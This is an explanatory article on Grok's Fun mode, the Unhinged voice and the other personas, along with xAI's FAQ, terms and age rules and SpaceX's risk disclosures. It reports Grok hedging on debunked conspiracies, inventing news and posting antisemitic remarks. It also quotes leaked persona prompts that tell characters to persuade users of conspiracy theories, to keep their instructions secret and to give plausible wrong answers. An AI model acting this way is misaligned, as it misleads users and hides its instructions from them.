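# Grok's personality modes: "Fun mode", the "Unhinged" voice and how they changed

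## What was Grok's "Fun mode", and why was it removed?

xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, launched the Grok chatbot in November 2023. Grok runs on a large language model, a program that has learned patterns from large amounts of text and writes replies by predicting one word after another. At first, xAI set Grok apart from ChatGPT and other rivals partly by marketing it as a chatbot with a sense of humour. Users could switch between a joking "Fun mode" and a plain "regular mode".

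A personality mode is a setting the user picks to change how Grok talks, as distinct from a change xAI makes to Grok's behaviour for everybody. Fun mode appears to have lasted about a year. In February 2025 xAI introduced a menu of voice personalities, including "Unhinged", which swears at the user. In July 2025 it added companions, which are animated characters with their own personalities. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026 and later renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence.

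### A chatbot with a sense of humour

xAI promoted Grok as funny from the first day. Its announcement on 4 November 2023 said Grok would answer with "a bit of wit" and had "a rebellious streak", and asked people who hate humour not to use it (Pringle, *Meet Grok*, 2023). The company said it had modelled Grok on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the British comic science fiction series about a guidebook to space, and promised answers to "spicy" questions that most other AI systems reject. New York Magazine's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Bot Is Anti-Woke. What Does That Mean?* (2023) collected Musk's own adjectives for Grok, including "based", "rebellious" and "maximum truth-seeking".

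xAI told the public that it wanted to help humanity in its search for knowledge, and that its tools should be useful to people of every background and political view. These aims sit a little awkwardly beside Grok's comedy. An early press article, reposted by AIPressRoom, raised the question of whether Grok was there to entertain X's users or to inform them about current events. The two modes look like one answer to that question, since they let users get information without the comedy.

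A company can give one chatbot two personalities without building two models, usually by changing the system prompt, which is a set of written instructions that the company places ahead of the user's words. The user does not normally see these instructions, but the model processes them together with the question. If the company adds an instruction to be sarcastic, the same model that wrote plain answers will write sarcastic ones.

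Fun mode most likely worked by changing the instructions Grok received when a user switched it on, although neither Pringle nor the first reviewers reported how xAI had made it. xAI has also changed Grok's instructions for every user, rather than for a particular mode. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that an update over a holiday weekend in July 2025 told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok afterwards posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Czopek thinks that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed too, so the new line may not have been the whole cause.

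### Fun mode and regular mode

For a few weeks, outsiders could not tell whether Grok would have a switch for its tone. The article on AIPressRoom left open whether the aggressive tone in the first screenshots would belong to the ordinary chatbot or to an opt-in "fun mode", which someone had spotted in a shared clip. When subscribers got access in December 2023, Grok started in Fun mode, and users who wanted plain answers had to change the setting. This matters for any argument that users chose the joking voice, because those who never changed the setting got it anyway.

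Grok at first had a small, paying audience. Only verified X users could join the early access programme, and Fortune's *xAI’s ‘rebellious’ Grok chatbot may amuse Elon Musk and his fans* (2023) described Grok as a bonus feature of Premium+, X's most expensive subscription, at $16 a month. xAI extended access to the cheaper Premium tier in March 2024 and to free users at the end of that year.

In November 2023, an X employee shared an example in which someone asked Grok when it is appropriate to listen to Christmas music and requested a vulgar answer. Grok replied "whenever the hell you want" and told anyone who objected to "shove a candy cane up their ass" and stay out of other people's affairs. Other screenshots from that month are similar in tone. Vice's *Elon Musk’s ‘GrokAI’ Is Beating the Competition In Generating Cringe*, published before the magazine could test Grok itself, describes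 one that Musk posted, in which a user asks how to recognise pubic lice and then gets a "more vulgar" version on request.

In both cases, the user had asked for the vulgarity, and Fortune likewise described Grok as vulgar "if asked". These examples are good evidence of what xAI and its circle wanted to advertise, but weaker evidence of how Fun mode behaved without such requests. Its answers to neutral questions are more useful for that. Asked how babies are made, Grok called the user "dear human" and used one censored swear word, but Vice judged the rest of the answer fairly tame. Asked about the Hillary Clinton email scandal, it opened with "buckle up, buttercup" and then gave an uncontroversial account that any other chatbot might have given, including the finding that there was no evidence of criminal intent.

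Regular mode dropped the jokey framing but was still informal. A writer at The Mary Sue, a culture site, used it to ask whether Musk was doing a good job of running Twitter. The answer was "a mixed bag, really", with new features that might bring in revenue on one side and concern about the loss of active users on the other.

### What the first reviewers found

The first published comparison of the two modes suggested that Fun mode changed more than the tone of Grok's answers, which would make the case against it more than a matter of taste. In December 2023, Jules Roscoe put two debunked conspiracy theories to both modes for Vice's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Pushing Misinformation and Legitimizing Conspiracies*.

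Roscoe asked Grok about Pizzagate, the conspiracy theory that politicians frequented a child sex trafficking ring in the basement of a Washington pizza restaurant. In Fun mode, Grok answered that it depends on whom you ask and that the truth was "probably somewhere in the middle". It said there was no concrete evidence for the more outlandish claims, but pointed to "strange coincidences" in leaked emails that mention pizza. In regular mode, it answered that several organisations had debunked the theory and that the Washington police had found no evidence for it. For comparison, Roscoe also asked ChatGPT, which flatly denied that Pizzagate was real.

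The other theory was that injured Gazans in videos of the war were "crisis actors", people hired to play victims. Fun mode again gave two sides, with "some evidence" that footage might be staged and some evidence to the contrary, and left the user to decide. Regular mode correctly answered that no evidence supports the claim, and cited two people whom fact-checkers had found not to be actors.

Roscoe reports one answer per question per mode and mentions no repeats, so the comparison consists of four answers. A chatbot's replies vary from one attempt to the next, and a second run might have come out differently. The pattern is still some evidence that the mode mattered. Suppose the mode made no difference, so that the chance of a two-sided answer was the same in either setting, *p* for Pizzagate and *q* for the crisis actors. The probability that Fun mode would hedge both times and regular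 mode neither time is then *p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*). Neither factor can exceed 1/4, so the probability cannot exceed 1/16. Luck is therefore a possible but somewhat weak explanation, provided that Roscoe did not choose to print these two questions because their results were so clear-cut.

Four answers are too few to show how often Fun mode gave credit to false stories, or whether it did so beyond conspiracy theories, where presenting "both sides" is an easy way to make a joke. They also don't show that regular mode was reliable. Asked in Fun mode what was happening in Gaza that day, Grok reported a ceasefire that did not exist, in prose about black holes and supernovas. Asked in regular mode for a timeline of events since 7 October, it invented a ceasefire with the Palestinian Authority, an American peace plan and a new border barrier, all in a sober tone. (ChatGPT declined to give a timeline,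 citing a January 2022 knowledge cutoff.) Roscoe also found smaller errors in answers about a mass shooting in Maine and a Russian bombing campaign, but did not specify the mode. Grok seems to have been unreliable on current events in both modes, and Vice found the inconsistencies unsurprising in a system that draws on X posts for its news.

The finding is narrower than the headline, because it rests on two questions with a known answer. Regular mode gave that answer, while Fun mode's replies were less clear. The model could evidently reply correctly, since it did so in regular mode. If the difference is real, then the instruction to be amusing, or whatever else xAI did to make Fun mode, affected the substance of the replies as well as their tone, and Fun mode was the default.

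Elizabeth Lopatto's review of Grok for the technology site The Verge, published on 8 December 2023, was mostly about its humour, and Lopatto did not find it funny. Lopatto compared Grok's answers to Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players complete sentences with deliberately tasteless phrases, and also criticised the bot's accuracy and xAI's decision to train it on X posts. According to the summary in Best of AI's *Why Is Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot So Unfunny?*, Lopatto complained that Grok relied on irreverence and shocking language and could not surprise. Lopatto did praise Janelle Shane's project AI Weirdness as an example of machine humour done well.

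Lopatto observed that Grok could sound aggressive but never turned the aggression on the person asking, as a genuinely funny person would. This was one reviewer's experience, and Vice had already seen screenshots of Grok roasting people based on their X timelines, so users could probably get insults on request. Still, the observation fits the published examples of Grok's default behavior. The Christmas answer, for instance, makes people who disagree with the user look bad. Fun mode was rude but sided with the user, whereas xAI built the Unhinged voice of 2025 to insult the user directly.

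### The removal in December 2024

xAI is usually said to have removed Fun mode in December 2024, but the evidence for that date is essentially one post on X, published on 13 December by Tech Dev Notes, which is not an xAI account.

xAI's own announcement that week about changes to Grok on X did not mention Fun mode, regular mode or the removal of either. The company was rolling out a new version of its Grok-2 model to all users for free, and described it as three times faster, more accurate, and better at following instructions and using languages other than English. The announcement also covered web search, citations, the Aurora image generator, a feature that redraws users from their profiles, a new Grok button on posts and lower prices for developers. It promised "unfiltered answers" and "amusing memes". *Musk's xAI to Roll Out New Free Version of Grok-2* (Wong, 2024), a short Bloomberg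 item on the announcement, covered the free access, the higher limits for subscribers and the new button, but did not mention modes either.

xAI did not confirm Fun mode's removal in the launch post, where one might have expected it to. The omission is weak evidence either way, because companies rarely list removed features in launch posts and can remove a menu option without announcing it.

Some evidence suggests the opposite. xAI still named Fun mode in a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) dated 2 January 2025, almost three weeks after the post by Tech Dev Notes. Press reports also mentioned it. Talk With Rattan's *Grok AI Could Soon Get an Inappropriate and Offensive Unhinged Mode* (2025), from 10 January, described the regular and Fun modes as already available, with only Unhinged still to come.

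Both documents are weaker evidence of Fun mode's availability than they appear. The same FAQ also listed Unhinged, but TechCrunch's *Grok may soon get an 'Unhinged Mode'* (2025) reported that this mode could not be found in Grok's web interface on X. If xAI listed a mode that users could not yet select, it may also have listed one that they could no longer select. Talk With Rattan was relaying the FAQ and TechCrunch's discovery of it. Its remark that Fun mode was available seems to be an inference from the list, and the site did not report trying to select the mode.

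The observer of X and the January version of xAI's FAQ could both be right, though this is conjecture. In December 2024 xAI was testing a Grok website and a phone app separate from X. A later version of the FAQ, which xAI (2025) dated 12 May, is for people who use the app and the website, and refers those who use Grok on X to X's own help pages. If the January version had the same scope, xAI could have removed the switch from X while still describing it, or planning it, for the app.

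By that May version, xAI no longer presented "fun" as one of two modes. Instead, users could ask Grok in their own words to be fun. The safest conclusion is that the old switch disappeared between December 2024 and May 2025, most likely in mid-December. The mid-December date is based on one outside post that xAI did not directly contradict.

xAI is not known to have given a public reason for removing Fun mode. Users without a subscription noticed on 6 December 2024 that they could send Grok up to ten messages every two hours, according to a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot 'Grok' is Now Free to All X Users*. PPC Land's *xAI makes Grok chatbot free for all X users* dates the formal announcement to 14 December, after a trial that began in November in a few regions, including New Zealand. The report of Fun mode's removal falls between those two dates. None of the reports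 from that month connects the removal to the free release or to the new model, though xAI may have wanted to retire a vulgar default as it opened Grok to everyone, and the new model may also have been a factor.

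## What does the "Unhinged" voice do, and how are the voice personalities made?

Musk first described Unhinged as a stronger version of Fun mode. In late March 2024, when Grok had a "normal" and a "fun" setting, he promised to add an "unhinged fun mode" soon, according to iPhone in Canada's *Grok AI Chatbot Coming to X Premium Subscribers This Week* (2024). He announced it again in early April as "Unhinged Mode".

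Users did not get the mode that year. According to B&T's *Musk's Grok goes off the rails*, an FAQ listed it in January 2025, before anyone could select it, and described its answers as "objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive", like those of an amateur stand-up comic who is still learning.

xAI finally released Unhinged on 23 February 2025, six days after launching Grok 3. It was one of several characters in the model's new voice feature, rather than a third text setting. Shortly before the release, TestingCatalog had reported "unhinged", "romantic" and "genius" options in the iPhone app in *xAI prepares iOS app for voice mode release with new personalities*, and guessed that xAI would start with only one or two voices.

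### The characters on the menu

All the personalities spoke with the same voice, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI screams louder than the competition*. Techzine's *Grok curses and screams as uncensored ChatGPT alternative* describes that voice as female. So Unhinged and Meditation differed only in what they said and how they said it. The personalities were available only on an iPhone, to people who paid for X's Premium+ tier or for SuperGrok, xAI's own subscription.

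The launch menu offered Storyteller, Romantic, Meditation, Conspiracy, Unlicensed Therapist, Grok Doc, Sexy, Professor and Unhinged. Users could also create their own characters. Reporters were mostly interested in the extreme ones. The Decoder reports that Sexy was an adults-only imitation of a phone sex operator, Professor was more academic in tone, and Unhinged swore constantly and humiliated the user. Other companies' voice modes suppressed swearing and moaning as far as possible. heise online's *Grok 3 offers voice mode especially for phone sex and conspiracy stories* attributes the difference to Musk's aim of building few or no guard rails into the models.

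The fullest description of the gentler characters is in *Voice* (2025) by Tech Dev Notes, an outside observer. It was published on 7 September and reproduces the instructions for each personality then on offer. xAI may have rewritten them since February, so the table below is only a rough guide to how the launch characters behaved.

| Name at launch | Name in September 2025 | What xAI's instructions asked for in September 2025 |
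|---|---|---|
| Unhinged | Unhinged | Swear heavily, have a strong opinion on everything, be willing to start a fight |
| Conspiracy | Conspiracy | Believe wild theories about everything and win the user over to them |
| Unlicensed Therapist | "Therapist" | Speak in a low, calm voice, listen carefully, suggest ways to improve oneself |
| Grok Doc | Grok "Doc" | Be a genius doctor with the best medical advice in the world |
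| Sexy | Sexy | Whisper, and take the lead in a sexual roleplay |
| Romantic | Romantic | Be a shy, flirtatious friend with a mild crush on the user |
| Storyteller | Storyteller | Tell a detailed story that lasts at least ten minutes |
| Meditation | Meditation | Guide the user as a zen master, with long pauses, and never stop |
| Professor | Not listed | None recorded |

The September list also has a plain Assistant, a shouting motivational coach, an Argumentative character that disagrees with everything, and a storyteller and a quiz for children.

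### Riley Goodside's phone call

The best-known example of Unhinged comes from AI researcher Riley Goodside, who posted a recording on 24 February 2025, the day after the release. Goodside kept interrupting Grok and asking it to yell louder. Ars Technica reported the result, and Mezha's *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot can now scream, swear, and mimic erotic conversations* quotes Goodside's summary, in which Grok "lets out an inhuman 30-second scream, insults me, and hangs up".

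Goodside had asked for the yelling, so the recording is better evidence of how far the voice would go when provoked than of how it treated ordinary callers. The insults are better evidence of its usual behaviour, because Goodside did not mention asking for them and The Decoder treats humiliation as part of the mode's default.

It is less clear why the call ended after half a minute of screaming. A language model can hang up only if the app gives it a way to, and the Unhinged instructions from September do not mention ending calls. xAI may have built such a function, or the connection may have dropped.

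### How one model plays many characters

The voice personalities rely on the system prompt, as Fun mode probably did. When a user picks Unhinged, the app puts xAI's text for that character ahead of the conversation, and every word of the reply then depends on that text as well as on what the user has said. In symbols, the model estimates

P(next word | personality prompt, conversation so far).

If the user switches from Unhinged to Meditation, the prompt in this expression changes, but the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training that determine its predictions, stay the same. Each reply becomes part of the conversation, and the personality prompt remains in front of it, so the character lasts from one turn to the next.

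Grok's website exposed the prompts in August 2025, which is good evidence that xAI makes its personalities this way. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* found prompts for characters including the conspiracy theorist, the doctor, the therapist and an animated companion called Ani. TechCrunch reported the exposure on 18 August, according to OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025), an entry in a public record of AI incidents. MediaPost's *xAI Developing 'Conspiracy Theorist' Companions, And More* described the characters as still in development, but Conspiracy had been on the voice menu since February.

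The exposure does not rule out that xAI also trained the model for these performances, since a prompt for a whisper or a scream works only if the system can already make the sound. Most of the prompts in the September record have two parts, one about the sound of the voice and one about the character. Meditation's voice, for instance, is slow and "ethereal", while the motivational coach's is "booming". Such directions would make little difference to a program that only wrote text, so they were presumably meant for whatever part of the system produced the speech.

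### What the prompts asked for

xAI wrote the conspiracy theorist as a comic type, who spends a lot of time on the message board 4chan and watches videos from Infowars, a conspiracy broadcaster. The prompt concedes that most people would call this character a lunatic, and then adds "but you sincerely believe you are correct". That line probably steers the model away from parody. xAI also set persuasion as the goal: the model was to convince the user of contrarian ideas that society may look down on, and to keep the user engaged with follow-up questions. This goes well beyond what Vice found in 2023, when Fun mode merely treated Pizzagate as an open question.

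404 Media also reports an instruction to convince users that "a secret global cabal" controls the world. Those words are not in the September text, so they may come from another character's prompt or an earlier version. The other lines 404 Media quotes from the conspiracist's prompt match the September text, which suggests xAI changed little between the two dates. The match would be weaker evidence of this if Tech Dev Notes had copied its text from the same leak.

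The Unhinged voice, which TechCrunch called an "unhinged comedian" in a headline, has a prompt made up mostly of demands in capital letters. xAI asked for extreme vulgarity, insane ideas, dark humour and sudden swings between comedy and complete seriousness. It also suggested some crude sexual material and told the model to do whatever it took to surprise the user.

The September prompt for Unhinged contains no instruction to insult the user. The closest is a line about not being afraid to start a fight. The launch prompt may have been more explicit, since xAI could edit the text at any time. The model may also have added the insults itself, having learned from its training text how vulgar, combative people tend to talk.

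A prompt controls a language model less tightly than a setting controls an ordinary program. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, made this point in July 2025, after a change to Grok's main system prompt preceded its antisemitic posts. Language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts", he said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and are still predicting the next word. If so, xAI could not know exactly what Unhinged would say just by reading its own instructions. It would have to test the character, ideally with people who interrupt it as persistently as Goodside did.

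The therapist and the doctor have much calmer prompts. xAI told the therapist to ask insightful questions and provoke deep thinking about life and wellbeing, and told the doctor to speak casually and briefly. At launch, xAI used the word "Unlicensed" to warn users not to take the therapist too seriously. By September it had replaced the word with quotation marks around "Therapist", and it also put them around "Doc". But in the recorded prompts, xAI told the model that it was a therapist or a genius doctor, without mentioning that it was unqualified or when it should send someone to a professional. xAI may have covered these points in training or in other instructions that apply to every character.

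Seven of the thirteen personalities had a line in their instructions about keeping the user engaged with follow-up questions, including the therapist, the doctor, Conspiracy and both of the amorous characters, but Unhinged did not. xAI also told Conspiracy, Argumentative and the motivational coach not to reveal their instructions to the user.

xAI used a further technique for Gork, a lazy and sarcastic character that the September record lists among the voices. Besides describing Gork, the prompt contains more than a dozen sample exchanges for the model to imitate. In one of them, someone asks for a good hike in Maine and Gork recommends the Grand Canyon. xAI wanted this character to give wrong but plausible answers to serious questions, and examples probably convey that sort of humour better than a description would.

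### Wider access and Tesla cars

In April 2025 xAI added live search, more languages and the ability to discuss what the phone's camera shows, first on the iPhone, as MacRumors' *Grok AI Gains Vision and Voice Features in iOS App* (2025) reports. Five months later, xAI still had not removed the instruction to stick to English from the prompts for the therapist, the doctor and several other personalities.

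Grok no longer had a single shared voice when xAI brought voice conversations to its website. Users could choose between five voices, named Ara, Eve, Rex, Sal and Grok, according to LatestLY's *Grok Voice Mode Rolling Out on Web Version*. By September 2025 the voice feature was open to all users, including those who did not pay.

Unhinged also reached drivers of cars made by Tesla, Musk's car company, who had never installed the Grok app. Before Tesla released Grok in its vehicles, someone who examines its software found a list of fourteen personalities in it, which Not Tesla App published in *Tesla Update 2025.20 Tear Down Reveals Grok Personalities and Icons*. The list contains the thirteen in the September record plus a language tutor. Mathews (2025) reports in *Elon Musk’s latest blending of business interests puts his Grok AI chatbot* that all new Teslas came with Grok from 12 July 2025.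 In its release note, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.26* (2025), Tesla invited drivers to choose a personality "ranging from Storyteller to Unhinged". They did not need a Grok account or subscription.

Grok in Tesla cars could only talk at first. Tesla later let it make phone calls, play music, adjust the climate control and open the glovebox, among other things, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s 2026 Summer Update*.

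### Bad Rudi

In the same month, xAI introduced its companions. The first two were Ani, a flirtatious anime girl, and Bad Rudy, a red panda that insulted users in graphic language, according to The Independent's *Musk’s AI company testing two ‘companions’*. Bad Rudy was in effect a visual version of the Unhinged voice. xAI also offered a family-friendly version of the panda, and users had to opt in separately to the vulgar one.

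Users soon shared conversations with Bad Rudy. In one, it answered "what's up" with "the sky" and implied that the user lived in her mother's basement. The American Bazaar reports that it told other users it wanted to bomb banks and replace babies' formula with whiskey.

On 14 July 2025 Musk wrote on X that the panda, its name now spelled Rudi because it was "so rude", was being tuned "to be less scary and more funny". His post gave no reason, but The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk adjusts Grok's AI panda after its foul-mouthed roasts* connects the change to the insults being widely shared. Musk did not explain how the panda was being tuned, but xAI could have made such a change within hours by rewriting the prompt.

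Bad Rudi stayed in the app after Musk promised a change of tone. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested Grok between November 2025 and January 2026. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found the character in the adult version of the app, discussing "a range of objectionable behaviors". The assessment does not compare the character with the July version, so it is hard to tell how much milder the panda had become.

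### Is Unhinged still available?

Unhinged is probably still available in December 2026, but the most recent known page to name it dates from April. Common Sense Media listed it among Grok's modes in January. The February version of *Grok*, a public guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, also listed it. In April, Tesla's help page for drivers, also titled *Grok*, still used the phrase "ranging from Storyteller to Unhinged". Common Sense Media's evidence is the strongest because its testers had used a range of the voice modes themselves, whereas a help page can easily stay online after the feature it describes is removed.

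Later evidence is less direct. On 18 July 2026 xAI began to label "mature voices" on Grok's website as 18+, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026), so it was still offering adult voices of some kind. In early September it added four voice presets with office-style names, such as "chief-of-staff" and "researcher". Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Web* (2026) records these additions but no removal of older voices. The iPhone app's notes from the same month list only general improvements to voice (Tech Dev Notes, *Grok Mobile*, 2026).

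xAI is not known to have announced the end of Unhinged. That is only mildly reassuring for anyone who likes the mode, because xAI does not seem to have announced the end of Fun mode either.

xAI, which now publishes under the name SpaceXSI, released its latest voice model, Grok Voice 3.0, on 14 October 2026. *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (SpaceXSI, 2026) presents it mainly as a tool for developers and customer support calls, and adds that Grok Voice handles millions of conversations a day across Tesla and SpaceX. The release does not settle whether the old characters remain, since xAI could place the same personality prompts in front of the new model.

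## How has xAI presented the modes as the user's choice?

xAI has let users pick how Grok talks since the chatbot's launch, but it has changed how it describes that choice. In January 2025 it wrote about Unhinged as something it had designed to be offensive. By May it was writing about an unhinged Grok as something a user could bring about by asking.

### Two versions of the FAQ

In its consumer FAQ of 2 January 2025, xAI listed Unhinged beside the regular and Fun modes and wrote that Unhinged's answers were "intended to be objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive", as TechCrunch reported. The mode was not yet available, but xAI was clearly planning to supply a product meant to offend.

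The 12 May version of xAI's *Consumer FAQs* (2025) uses the same three adjectives and the same comparison with an amateur stand-up comic, but presents the behaviour as the result of a user's instruction. Users "could instruct Grok to be 'unhinged'", which "may result in" Grok talking like that comic and "sometimes being objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive". In the other, harmless examples, a user could ask for a "fun" Grok that jokes like an uncle who juggles at the dinner table, or for a wizard. xAI sums this up as "You direct the interaction with Grok."

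The behaviour is the same in both versions, but in the May version it starts with the user's instruction rather than with xAI's mode. Offensiveness is also now a possible, occasional result rather than the purpose.

By then the Unhinged voice had been out for eleven weeks. Users could get it without instructing Grok themselves, by tapping a name on a menu that applied xAI's hidden prompt. xAI mentions this option in the same paragraph of the FAQ, where it says that users control Grok through their choice of features, "ex., choosing different personas", as well as through their words and tone. The FAQ is therefore accurate, but its example of an unhinged Grok is one where the behavior comes mostly from the user's own instructions.

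xAI may have rewritten the page simply because a list of three modes would have been out of date, as Fun mode had apparently gone and Unhinged had become a voice. The company does not seem to have revised the page since. A copy from June 2026, four months after SpaceX took over xAI, was still dated 12 May 2025.

### What users agreed to

xAI did once write an explicit consent rule for Unhinged. Under xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025), in force from 2 January, users were not permitted to use the mode "unless you agree to interact with such material". This is the clearest opt-in that xAI is known to have put in writing.

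On 14 February, nine days before releasing the voice, xAI introduced new terms that dropped the rule and no longer mentioned Unhinged. This was probably tidying up, since xAI also cut the description of Temporary Chat, an unrelated test feature, from the same passage. xAI may also have asked for consent inside the app. Still, the written rule seems to have applied only before anyone could use the mode.

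Both versions of the terms also warned generally that Grok's output may be offensive, objectionable or inappropriate, which xAI attributed to AI being "probabilistic in nature". They also warned that Grok may produce "incomplete, incorrect, or offensive" output that does not represent xAI's views. In the February terms' passages on output, xAI therefore treated offensive answers as accidents, but nine days after those terms took effect, subscribers could choose a voice designed to be offensive.

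xAI's January contract terms already made users responsible for "Content", which included Grok's replies as well as their own words. The new wording in the FAQ, "You direct the interaction with Grok", therefore did not shift legal responsibility to them. It is an explanation for customers, and xAI noted in February that the FAQ is not part of the contract.

xAI has since made the contract firmer. In SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 27 October, the company adds that it is "not responsible for User Content", and it excludes liability for emotional harm as far as the law allows. Neither point was spelled out in the terms of February 2025. Software companies commonly write such clauses to cover everything they offer, so they reveal little about xAI's view of Unhinged in particular.

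### Age rules and age checks

xAI has kept the same basic age rule throughout. Users must be at least 13, or older where their country requires it, and they need a parent's permission until they turn 18. xAI has also warned throughout that Grok may produce coarse language, crude humour, sexual situations or violence, and has urged parents to monitor their teenagers' use. Its account of what leads to such output has changed in much the same way as the FAQ.

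| Date | Document | What the output depends on | What the user must do about age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2025 | Terms | "how a user interacts with the Service" | Be at least 13 |
| 14 February 2025 | Terms | "how you choose to interact with the Service" | Confirm that they are old enough |
| 12 May 2025 | FAQ | "the features that you choose to use" | Confirm that they are at least 13 |
| 27 October 2026 | Terms | The features chosen, the settings and "the prompts you provide" | Confirm that they are old enough |

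xAI also softened its description of the output itself. In February and May 2025 it warned of output that was "not appropriate for all ages". By October 2026 this had become output "that you may consider inappropriate for a particular context", which makes it sound more like a matter of opinion.

The age rules in these documents set no higher limit for Unhinged, so a 15-year-old with a parent's permission could apparently use it without breaking them. But IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Urges You To Use Grok Unhinge Mode These Holidays*, from December 2025, describes the mode as clearly labelled 18+ in the app. The article is not very reliable about the menu, because it also lists Fun mode as available a year after its apparent removal. There is better evidence that xAI labelled "mature voices" 18+ on its website in July 2026. According to Common Sense Media, the app as a whole had lower ratings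 in January 2026, 13+ in Apple's store and Teen in Google's.

An 18+ label keeps teenagers out only if xAI knows how old its users are, and it seems to have mostly relied on what they reported. For early 2025, the only evidence is xAI's terms. In January, xAI asked users for accurate registration details, and in February it also required them to confirm their age, but neither version of the terms described a check. A year later, Common Sense Media found that xAI asked only for a self-reported birthdate at Grok sign-up and did not enforce its rule on parental permission.

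Some users may not even have given a birthdate. Under the 2025 terms, people in some places could use Grok without logging in, and Tesla drivers did not need a Grok account.

By October 2026, xAI could import a date of birth from a linked X profile, though the user may have entered that date themselves too. xAI also promised safeguards for minors "as required by applicable law", which could mean proper checks in countries that require them but commits xAI to little elsewhere. xAI is not known to have explained how it enforces the 18+ label.

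### The case for letting users choose

xAI's position is at its strongest when an adult picks Unhinged for their own amusement. People differ in what they find funny, and some pay to sit in the front row while a comedian insults them. If they want the same from a chatbot, it is hard to see whom they wrong by getting it, and a company that refused would be imposing its own taste on them. The name "Unhinged" is fair warning. The user has to select the mode, and can leave it by selecting another.

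Unhinged is easier to defend than Fun mode because users have to select it, whereas Fun mode was on by default when subscribers first got Grok. A separate rude mode may even help people who dislike rudeness, because xAI has less reason to make the ordinary assistant insulting if people who want insults can choose that mode from a menu.

Letting users choose a chatbot's personality is also normal in the industry. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it listed eight styles for ChatGPT, including Friendly, Quirky and Cynical. This supports xAI on the principle that users may set a chatbot's tone. It gives less support on how extreme the tone may be, because OpenAI did not offer any of the eight as a mode intended to offend. eSafety, the Australian regulator, also describes Grok's personalities, including "unhinged" and "sexy", as options that users choose to suit their preferences.

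xAI stated its general principle in the May FAQ: people "aged 13 and above" should be able to use Grok as they like, provided that they obey the law, harm nobody and respect xAI's guardrails. The age limit is awkward. Much of the argument's force comes from the idea that adults can decide for themselves what they want to hear, and xAI extends it to 13-year-olds.

In March 2026 Musk offered a different standard for Grok's image tool, saying that anything allowed in an R-rated film is allowed there, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. One could defend a swearing voice in the same way, but the comparison works only if somebody checks ages, because American cinemas are supposed to turn away unaccompanied children under 17 from R-rated films.

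### Musk's party advice and the demand for adult content

Musk has promoted Unhinged as entertainment for groups. On 26 December 2025 the X account DogeDesigner reshared a video in which he recommends asking Grok for a "vulgar roast" of someone at a party. IBTimes UK reports that he then suggests following up with "make it even more vulgar" and "use forbidden words". The outlet presents this as holiday advice but does not date the original recording, so Musk may have said it earlier in the year. He also posted that people who had not tried the voice were "missing out".

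Using the mode at a party complicates the argument from choice, because the person who turns it on may not be the one it insults. According to IBTimes UK, Musk also said that users can get commentary on photos taken at the party. Friends often enjoy this sort of teasing, and a host may know who will laugh. But guests have to settle consent among themselves, and one user choosing a personality in the app doesn't mean the others have agreed to be teased.

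Some evidence suggests that many people choose Grok's adult features. In *The Most Popular Grok Feature Is, Apparently, Exactly What You Think*, an Engadget article of 25 June, Bell (2026) reported that "NSFW" uses (sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work) account for "well over half" of Grok's traffic. Bell took this figure from another report.

A small group of heavy users could produce the reported share of traffic. Suppose that traffic means requests, and that out of every ten users, one makes 18 sexual requests a day and the other nine make one ordinary request each. Sexual requests would then be 18 out of 27, or two thirds of the total, but would all come from one user in ten. The real numbers may be very different.

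The figure is also a poor guide to demand for Unhinged, because people who want sexual images may have little in common with people who want a voice to swear at them. It is some evidence, though, that users don't just try Grok's adult features once and forget them.

### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX described the same modes quite differently when it prepared to sell shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 20 May, three months after taking over xAI. The passage about the modes also appears in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June. PC Gamer quotes much of the passage from the May filing, and *SpaceX Warns That Grok’s NSFW AI Is Risky Business* (2026), a news report on the same filing, quotes the phrase "heightened risks" from it.

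SpaceX gives the "Spicy" mode of Grok's image generator and the "Unhinged" voice mode as examples of its less reserved features. It says such features are meant to give users "greater flexibility and control", then tells investors that the modes present "heightened risks" because they may be "more irreverent and harsher than our standard offerings".

The risks include damage to SpaceX's reputation, explicit content, misinformation, sexual or exploitative images of people who did not consent, copyright trouble, and content that people might consider harassing, abusive or discriminatory. SpaceX does not say which mode carries which risk. Only the image generator can produce the images. Harassing or abusive content is an obvious risk with a voice that insults people, and misinformation could come from either mode.

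SpaceX adds that these features could lead to lawsuits, action by regulators, a backlash from users or advertisers, and limits on where it can offer them. It says new laws might also force it to change or withdraw its "less constrained modes", and warns that features with "more user-directed" output may attract closer attention from regulators. xAI had told customers, as a kind of reassurance, that they direct the interaction, but SpaceX told investors that user direction could add to its legal risk.

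The two statements are compatible, since a regulator can hold a company responsible for a product that the user controls. But SpaceX evidently did not expect the user's choice to always protect it from regulators and courts.

American securities law requires a company to tell investors about the main things that could go wrong, so the passage is not an admission that Unhinged has harmed anyone. Companies tend to be thorough, partly because investors find it harder to sue over a risk they were warned about, and the same part of the prospectus covers solar flares and collisions with space debris. The warning is good evidence that SpaceX and its lawyers took the risk seriously enough to name the mode, but it does not show how likely they thought the harm was.

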